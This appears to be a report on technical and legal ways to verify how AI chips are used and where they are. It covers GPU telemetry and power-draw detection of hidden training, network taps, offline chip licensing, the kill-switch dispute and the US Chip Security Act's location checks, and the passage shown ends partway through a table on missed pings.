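Each puzzle uses a different part of the GPU. The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to AI because it uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. The memory puzzle takes up GPU memory with random data. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights alongside it, the model and the random data did not both fit, so part of the data moved to the host and the answers slowed visibly.

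The first three puzzles run continuously. Over ten-minute trials they used extra power and memory, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably slowed the GPU's text generation. The memory puzzle runs only at random moments up to two minutes apart, and its effect on power and speed was negligible. However, it takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. That may be acceptable for a chip that is supposed to be idle or running something small, but a company that serves a large model would lose most of the memory it paid for.

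The experiment shows that other work on a GPU measurably affects its response times, but not how reliable a monitoring system based on those times would be. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and did not measure rates of false alarms or missed cases. They describe the timings as indicators, not cryptographic proof. A slow answer also doesn't show whether the competing work was training, which might break a rule, or inference (running a finished model), which might not. The puzzles cannot help with a device that sends nothing, because there is no response to time.

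In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify what kind of work a GPU is doing. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia's management software already provides, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which were not in its training data.

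The readings give the classifier physical evidence of the chip's work. In training, the chip first computes the model's output, then works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an operator can't train the model without it.

The high accuracy depends on readings that have not been tampered with. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot switch off the counters, alter their values, or feed invented data to the monitor, and they note that ensuring this would require protection in the hardware. Their results may therefore apply sooner to a cloud company monitoring its tenants, who do not control the host, than to a regulator monitoring the cloud company.

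Even if nobody falsified the readings, checks on a large fleet would produce many false alarms. The classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training runs but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other runs. If 100 of 10,000 chips were secretly used for training and the rest were doing other work, a single check at those rates would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 300 of the others. Only about a quarter of the flags would be right. A flag could justify a request for a transcript, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

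### Evidence from outside the chip

If the chip can't keep a trustworthy log, or its operator withholds it, the verifier can look for evidence elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check whether operators that use thousands of chips for months are complying with an agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The survey concludes that there are plausible ways to build all six, but that operators will probably be able to get around the technical ones until those have been substantially researched and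 tested.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a complete system centred on such taps, intended for an agreement between rival states that do not trust each other's chips. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

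In this system, the taps send only hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic contains. When the verifier picks some hashes at random, the operator must load the matching data into an isolated computing facility in the data centre, where each side has its own machines. These machines rebuild the request, repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules. They release a verdict only if their results match.

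The arrangement changes what a missing record can prove. When an operator withholds the latest entries of a log that its own chip wrote, the verifier can't tell whether those entries exist. With a tap, the verifier already has a hash of the data and knows that something passed along the cable at that time. Cankaya distinguishes three outcomes:

- If the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge outright.
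- If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different result, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate.
- If the two sides' machines disagree with each other, they release no verdict, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

The verifier would also notice if a tap went silent, because it expects a steady stream of hashes, but the silence could have as many causes as a missed check-in. Cankaya acknowledges that a technical mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Excusing every fault would make cheating safer, but treating every fault as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse. The working paper calls for the parties to agree on a procedure for telling faults from cheating but does not design one.

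A power meter on a chip's supply cable can show whether the chip is unplugged or is working while its operator withholds its reports. A verifier who has only the logs can't tell these two cases apart. If the operator says the chip is off but the cable is carrying several hundred watts, the statement is false.

Finer measurements can show whether the work matches what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of GPU current with a Rogowski coil, a loop placed around a wire to measure its current. Kimpson trained a detection model only on the permitted states, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among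 declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The model also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Whoever monitors the GPUs would have to combine the alarms with other evidence, for example by asking for the computations from the minutes around each alarm.

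The verifier should own the meter, because operators can alter the chip's own readings and because the accuracy of those readings may be undocumented. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on chips of the A100's generation. An external meter can have a known accuracy, but someone has to install, calibrate and guard it.

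Inspectors can tell from power and traffic that a chip was busy, and they can check the operator's account of the work by repeating it. The survey suggests combining the two. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work, estimate how much computing all of it needed, and compare that estimate with what the sensors recorded. If the declared work needed less computing than the sensors recorded, the log would be incomplete. This resembles the cross-check against a site's total capacity, except that inspectors would not need to know that every chip was running.

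The sampling formula also applies to these checks, with individual requests in place of chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives an example that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove a computation was correct without revealing the data. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 100 extra GPUs could produce proofs for about 11,000 of them. If no check failed that day, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, despite checking only one in 1.6 million.

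Repeating a run is hard because the hashes match only if the second run is identical to the first. Under the online version of the working paper, one commenter argued that every part of the software would have to behave identically each time, and that this would slow down most legitimate work. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but maintained that training is much harder to repeat.

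Shavit's question was about training, but the basic version of Cankaya's system watches the cables that link servers to the outside world. In training, most of the traffic passes between servers, over connections so fast that tapping them is expensive and difficult. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. For now, outside measurement could more easily show that undeclared training was taking place than confirm the details of a training transcript.

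All of these methods also require access to the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme that would place special-purpose verification devices in data centres and let both sides run confidential checks in one data centre that they have both verified. It concludes that such a scheme appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

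### Data centres that the verifier does not know about

A verifier can attach taps and meters only to a data centre it knows about. Another commenter on Cankaya's paper made this objection, writing that the system needs "at minimum, mutually trusted chip tracking". Otherwise, a government working with its own companies could secretly build a data centre and do the forbidden work there. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, and described the solutions as "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

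The reply is reasonable for a paper about monitoring a known building, but it limits what the system can guarantee. The survey also separates accounting for all activity in known data centres from showing that nobody has a hidden one, or a large scattered collection of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise treat the location of chips as a separate problem. They discuss physical inspections, which could begin immediately but need access to data centres, and mechanisms on the chip that would attest to its location remotely.

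Strict monitoring of known sites may make hidden ones more attractive. The commenter who criticised the cost of repeating computations argued that if monitored machines become slow and expensive to use, both honest and dishonest operators will move work to unmonitored ones. A cheap monitoring system would reduce that incentive, and Cankaya aims for one that costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent.

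Shavit's directory addresses the problem more directly because it starts from the chips a manufacturer has made instead of the buildings an operator has declared. If a factory has shipped 52,000 chips and inspectors can account for 50,000, they know that 2,000 are missing, but not where they are. The survey's methods for finding them are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology and can find unlisted sites, but how well the first two work depends largely on how many people know about a hidden data centre and how loyal they are.

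## Chips that need a renewed licence to keep working

Shavit's directory can show that 2,000 chips are missing, but inspectors still have to find them. Offline licensing would make the missing chips stop working even if no one found them. A chip runs for a set time or a set amount of computation and then needs a new licence, which is a small file signed by a regulator or another issuer. The issuer can refuse to sign if the operator has not sent its usage logs.

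Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the scheme for AI chips in January 2024. It is "offline" in that the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer. In the same month, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed similar "operating licences" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They suggest using the licences when an owner has acquired a chip in breach of export terms, or when a user refuses a legally required verification process. The second case would cover an operator that withholds its logs.

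### From issue to expiry

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that runs in a chip's firmware.

1. The owner sends the regulator a list of chip identity numbers, by email if necessary. The regulator checks that the owner may use the chips and signs a licence for each one. The licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock.
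2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before. It then records the number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. While the chip works, it subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence in its storage. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computation until the owner supplies one.

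Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a data-centre GPU running at a typical 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other possible meters, including elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. A licence based on elapsed time runs out even if the chip is switched off, whereas an owner could save a licence that measures use and run the chip on it years later.

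Before signing a licence, the issuer checks whether the chip's operator has sent a usage log. The chip itself does not check this. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator could also ask for an attestation that the chip has used the earlier ones.

The issuer's records also limit what an operator can hide. If the issuer has signed twelve of Petrie's sample licences for a chip, the chip has run for at most 1.2 × 10¹⁶ cycles under them, whatever is in its logs. But the records don't show what the chip computed, and an operator that sends a convincing false log will get its next licence.

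### What exists today

Some products already have parts of this system. Intel On Demand sells licences that unlock extra functions on Intel processors, and in 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs. Petrie expected a licensing mechanism to be simpler than the mining limit, because the chip would not need to distinguish between kinds of work. He estimated three months for a firmware proof of concept and six for a more robust version.

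Nvidia's H100 already verifies its firmware and blocks a return to older versions, which Petrie considers the main requirements. It is less clear whether the H100 has enough protected memory to record used licences. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, each writable only once. If every licence uses one bit, 60 spare bits would last five years with monthly licences but only two months with daily ones. The chip could avoid this problem by sending a fresh nonce with each request, as in attestation, so an old licence would not match.

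A firmware lock would be vulnerable to physical attacks. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" on the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a minor but essential function, such as routing data. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. The blocks require a new chip design, so they could not be added to chips already in use.

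The feasibility reviews are cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes research on hardware licensing for AI as nascent and raises the question of how a scheme could handle hundreds of thousands of chips. In 2026 Ansari classed licensing built on existing commercial security features as near-term, but concluded that a version able to resist a determined state still needed research and development. Hardware off-switches and flexHEG, a design that puts the checks in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, also needed this work.

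### What a missing report means under a licence

In the earlier cases, a regulator that heard nothing from a chip had to find the chip or put pressure on its owner. A licensed chip stops working unless the issuer renews its licence. Petrie's 2025 paper explains that the chip has to stop by default because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. A stolen chip would use up its allowance just as one in a registered data centre would, and would then stop without a renewal.

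An isolated network is also less of an obstacle to licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes computing quotas under a national regulator or treaty body, allows for manual check-ins and licences on physical media, so an operator could carry requests out of the building and bring licences back on a storage device.

The licence issuer still doesn't know why a report is missing. It can limit the chip's use anyway, but then honest operators may lose use of their chips too. Under a licensing scheme, a lost email could stop a working machine, whereas a mistaken entry in a chip registry does no damage until someone acts on it.

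Some silent chips would keep running, because older chips without the mechanism need no licence, and a smuggler's front company could keep applying for licences and passing them to whoever has the chips. Petrie points out that the front company would have to file false applications, and that a regulator could stop issuing licences for any chips that inspectors found to be missing. CNAS suggests in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that issuers address the same weakness by combining licences with another check, such as location verification.

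### How much a silent operator could compute

Suppose an operator reports honestly until its chips receive new licences and then sends nothing more. The most it can compute without reporting is

C = N × r × u × T

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and T is the licence period in seconds. For 1,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 per cent utilisation and 30-day licences, this gives

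1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is enough to train Chinchilla about 1.8 times, but a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An operator would need about 9,600 such chips to reach the EU figure without renewing a licence. To keep an operator with 100,000 chips below that figure, each licence would have to last less than three days.

The result depends on the utilisation figure. A licence that counts time or clock cycles doesn't limit how efficiently the chip works, so a cautious regulator would assume 100 per cent, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁴. A licence that counts operations would limit the total directly. Spare licences also raise the total, so a chip with one licence in use and two in storage can do three times as much computation before it stops.

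Shorter licences lower the bound but leave less time to repair a fault. Suppose 1,000 honestly run chips have licences of T days that expire at evenly spread times, and each chip requests a new licence only when its old one expires. If an outage prevents renewal for d days, the share of chips that stop is d/T, and all of them stop if the outage lasts T days or longer.

| Licence period | Most that 1,000 silent chips can compute | Honest chips stopped by a 12-hour outage | Honest chips stopped by a three-day outage |
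|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²² | 500 | 1,000 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²³ | 71 | 429 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 17 | 100 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 33 |

These numbers may understate the harm, because the chips in a large training run depend on one another and losing 17 can interrupt the other 983. Operators could avoid most stoppages by renewing early. If they always renewed with a week left, a three-day outage would stop no chips. But if unused time carried over, a chip could hold up to 37 days of allowance, which would raise the bound by almost a quarter.

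Petrie's 2025 design uses licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But each security block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. If a storm cut both the electricity and the network, every chip would need a new licence on restarting, even if its old one still had time left. The 2024 firmware design handles this better because a chip can store unused licences, although the chip still loses whatever remained of the licence in use.

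### Stopping, slowing and a grace period

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its licence expires. According to Ansari, the RAND scheme would reduce it to 1 per cent of its normal performance. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) investigated how a chip could slow AI work without shutting down. They wanted to restrain a dangerous AI model, but the same circuits could also enforce licences. They object to a full shutdown because it also disrupts harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure.

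Simulations of an Nvidia A100 running parts of language models tested several restrictions on its memory system. Reducing a shared memory cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80 per cent while the model processed a prompt, but had almost no effect while it generated the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the generation of the answer. A chip would therefore need more than one restriction to slow both stages. The added circuits would be tiny, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. The simulations covered only inference, so they do not show how much the restrictions would slow training.

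Another option is a grace period, in which the chip would continue at full speed for some days after the deadline while the operator and the issuer looked for the fault. The table compares the options for the same 1,000 chips, assuming that all work slows by the same proportion.

| What happens at expiry | Further operations in the next 30 days | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops | None | All work ends until a licence arrives |
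| It slows to 1% | 1.0 × 10²² | A two-second calculation takes over three minutes |
| It slows to 20% | 2.1 × 10²³ | A two-second calculation takes ten seconds |
| It runs normally for seven days, then stops | 2.4 × 10²³ | None, if someone fixes the fault within a week |

If a chip slows down instead of stopping when its licence expires, there is no fixed limit on unreported use. At 20 per cent of full speed, a chip with a 30-day licence could do another full licence's worth of work every 150 days. At 1 per cent this would take more than eight years, which is close enough to stopping for most regulatory purposes, but would also make the chip nearly useless to most users. A grace period keeps the limit but raises it. A 30-day licence with seven days' grace permits as much computing as a 37-day licence, but the missed deadline warns the issuer and the operator a week before the chip stops.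 An issuer could also combine the two by allowing a week at full speed and then 1 per cent, so that an honest operator had time to repair the fault and could still run small jobs afterwards.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia rejects any mechanism that would let anyone but the user disable its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a mechanism would help hackers and be a permanent flaw that users could not control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

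CNAS had already distinguished licensing from this kind of control in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which says that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and does not advocate one. The owner knows when the licence will run out, and the issuer cannot end it early. The licensing key also gives nobody access to the user's data, unlike Clipper's escrowed keys.

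This answers the objection about secret access better than the one about outside control. An issuer can still shut down a chip by refusing to renew its licence, although the chip will work until the current licence expires. An owner with a 90-day licence may have weeks to appeal or find another supplier, but when licences last one day, the issuer's power is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. A regulator that shortens licences to reduce unreported computing therefore strengthens Nvidia's objection.

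The issuer's signing key is a single point of failure of the kind Nvidia warns about. A thief who copied it could sign unlimited licences, so unreported use would no longer be limited. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could renew its licence and all of them would eventually stop working. Petrie proposes secure storage, backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several regulators must sign each licence. If any two of three regulators could issue a licence, a thief with only one key could not issue any, and renewals could continue after one key was lost.

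Shared signing also makes it harder for one government to abuse its position, because no government could grant or block a licence alone. However, the group would have to agree on what to do if members stopped responding. Ansari notes that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several countries are still concepts without detailed designs.

Nvidia also points out that its GPUs are used in CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a sudden stop could endanger people. *Secure, Governable Chips* would apply the mechanisms mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would leave out most GPUs built into medical equipment. A hospital that analyses scans on data-centre chips would still face this risk. The issuer could give such users much longer licences without weakening the scheme much. Under the assumptions used above, eight chips with one-year licences could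 perform about 10²³ operations, a tenth of what 1,000 chips could do in 30 days.

Foreign buyers' distrust is harder to resolve through design. In 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reported that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one. If a suspected control can cause this reaction, an openly acknowledged one would probably deter some buyers. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one party having that much leverage over them.

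In a press article carried by CNAS (2024), Tim Fist, who co-wrote both CNAS reports, defended hardware controls by noting that a network of seismometers supports treaty limits on underground nuclear weapons tests. The comparison works better for usage logs than for licences, because a seismometer can detect a test but cannot switch off another country's equipment.

CNAS also gives a practical reason for buyers to accept licences: they could allow exports to countries that might otherwise face tighter restrictions because of smuggling. Buyers with no other source of advanced chips may agree, but those with another supplier have less reason to. US legislators have concentrated on a less drastic control. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular location checks among the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, but does not list a kill switch.

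## US bills on chip location and the problem of chips that do not answer

The Chip Security Act would direct the US government to require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in a forbidden country. It would not make a chip stop working. How the bill treats a chip that does not answer has changed between drafts.

### From a 2025 bill to the 2026 defence package

Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version of the bill. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the House version, which dates from 15 May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress defined a "chip security mechanism" loosely, as any security mechanism based on software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The deadlines for requiring such a mechanism and for a reporting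 duty were both originally 180 days after enactment, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. In August 2025 Huizenga offered a version for that year's defence bill. That version, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended both deadlines to a year but did not become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported a move to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures aimed at China, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. In November, all three were still slated for possible inclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten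 China's access* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, citing a Bloomberg report that leaders could release the package within days. They had not done so as of 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final package would very probably become law.

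The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The US Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text* includes Russia among those countries and lets the Secretary of State designate others from an existing US list. The Chip Security Act is meant to find chips that reach China through a buyer in a third country, which a sales ban alone does not reveal.

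### What the text would require

The most recent detailed wording is in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an amendment to the House defence bill dated 28 June 2026. The negotiators' final text may differ. The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a chip security mechanism for any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary adds. The rules would cover chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not chips inside the United States.

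An exporter that could show a chip is not in China would not need to know which building in Malaysia holds it or what it computes. The amendment lists several acceptable kinds of evidence, and a failure would look different for each.

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. An auditor would fail to find the chip, or fail to get into the building.
- Periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that every chip is accounted for. The company would be unable or unwilling to make the statement.
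- Ping-based location verification, which limits where a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place. The reply would not arrive, or would arrive too late.
- Any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An attestation in this list is a company's formal statement about its chips. The chips do not sign anything, so a data centre could satisfy the rule without any of its chips contacting a verifier.

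The Secretary could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents the method as the companies' choice, but under the June wording they could choose only if Commerce let them.

The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This is weaker than a ban. Nobody could cite the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but the same list of provisos leaves the government's other export-control powers intact. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

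#### Whether silence is something to report

The House bill of May 2025, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A missed check-in would hardly have met that test, since it has many innocent causes. A later draft substitute, posted by the House Rules Committee, kept the same test.

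The committee's March 2026 text reversed the burden of proof by requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A one-word change in June made reporting optional.

| Version | What would lead to a report | Would a chip that stops answering count? |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Not by itself |
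| Committee text, March 2026 | The final rule "includes" a duty to report any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Yes, after a reasonable time for repair |
| Amendment, June 2026 | The final rule "may include" the same duty | Only if Commerce adopts the duty |

If a chip relied on pings and stopped answering them, the June text would allow, but not oblige, Commerce to require a report. The rule would also have to define a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A one-week limit would produce many reports about broken switches, while a six-month limit would give a smuggler six months before a report was due. The amendment also leaves open who must report, telling Commerce to seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement covers.

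Breaking the Act or its regulations would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter could therefore face penalties for failing to file a required report, even if the chip was in the right building and had only stopped responding because its network card broke. The chip's failure to respond would not itself be an offence.

The amendment would also allow Commerce to keep a registry of each covered chip's location and current end user, and to demand the information it needs from designers, sellers and others. The registry is also optional. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that it should be compulsory. The argument is strong for pings, which depend on a registry. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and non-random audits would give an operator time to prepare.

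### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

The ping adds a stopwatch to the first steps of remote attestation: a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives after t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ (v × t) / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels in both directions. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres. To allow for faster radio links, a verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and accept a radius of 1,500 kilometres.

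Every delay makes the circle larger. Cables do not run straight, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. At fibre speed, five milliseconds of signing adds 500 kilometres to the radius. An operator can make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light. This holds only if the device key has not left the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access may be able to extract such keys, and propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead.

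The circle's usefulness depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is roughly 2,200 kilometres from the nearest part of the mainland, so a server there can rule out the mainland for any chip that replies within about 20 milliseconds. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds, and signing the reply could take the chip most of that time. Adding servers elsewhere helps, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

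GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts the lower precision for the same reasons. A regulator checking whether a chip is in China can tolerate an error of several hundred kilometres in most places.

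Only a fast reply is conclusive. A slow reply may come from a chip in a distant country or from a chip in the right country on a congested network, and a missing reply gives no information about distance. Under the March and June wording, the mechanism could not confirm from either a slow or a missing reply that the chip had not been diverted.

Some chips cannot reply even though nothing is wrong. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little about chips that are being shipped or stored before installation. A chip could spend two months in a crate and miss eight weekly checks. The paper suggests using pings for first detection, then sending inspectors or demanding a video walkthrough when something looks wrong.

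### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Feldgoise described the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview with Tavenner. The researchers reviewed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

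The researchers compared inspections and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one doubtful input. It still depends on the range of scenarios and on how the model represents smugglers, whose methods outsiders know mainly from schemes that failed.

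CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". This is more cautious than IAPS's 2024 estimate that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The IAPS estimate does not include the physical inspections that CSET would add to follow up leads.

The CSET researchers support location verification with reservations. They expect it to generate leads for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, and to make smuggling more expensive. They think no one can know how much smuggling it would deter. They also say the methods have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention.

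Pings also cannot reach a data centre on an isolated network, so verifying its location requires other evidence, such as an inspector's visit to the registered address.

CSET would at first let companies use any method that met the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, because an exporter running them would have a conflict of interest: it would have to report its own customers, and might accept their excuses too easily. CSET also recommends that one central body stay responsible for checking each chip, even after the chip changes hands.

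### How many silent chips have been diverted

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such estimates are, because they rest on the cases investigators have detected.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 1,000,000 exported chips are supposed to answer a regular ping, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, have been diverted. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the diverted chips do not answer, and that 3 per cent of the other 980,000 miss any given check for ordinary reasons.

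- Silent and diverted: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000
- Silent and not diverted: 980,000 × 0.03 = 29,400
- Share of silent chips that are diverted: 19,000 / 48,400 = 39 per cent

A chip that does not answer is almost 20 times as likely to have been diverted as a chip picked at random, so a missed ping is a useful lead, but most chips that do not answer have not been diverted. If the true diversion rate were 0.2 per cent, only 6 per cent of them would have been. A missed ping could therefore justify an inspection in a country where diversion is more common, but hardly even a phone call in one where it is rare.

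Waiting for a second missed check seems to solve the problem if undiverted chips miss each check independently. Only 3 per cent of the 29,400 undiverted chips that missed the first check, or 882, would also miss the second. If 95 per cent of the diverted chips that missed the first check also miss the second, 18,050 of them remain, and about 95 per cent of the chips that missed both checks are diverted.

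However, honest misses are not independent, because chips behind an air gap miss every check. Suppose 9,800 of the 29,400 honest misses come from these chips and the rest from random faults.

| Missed checks in a row | Silent diverted chips | Other silent chips, if misses are independent | Share diverted | Other silent chips, if 9,800 are isolated | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 29,400 | 39% | 29,400 | 39% |
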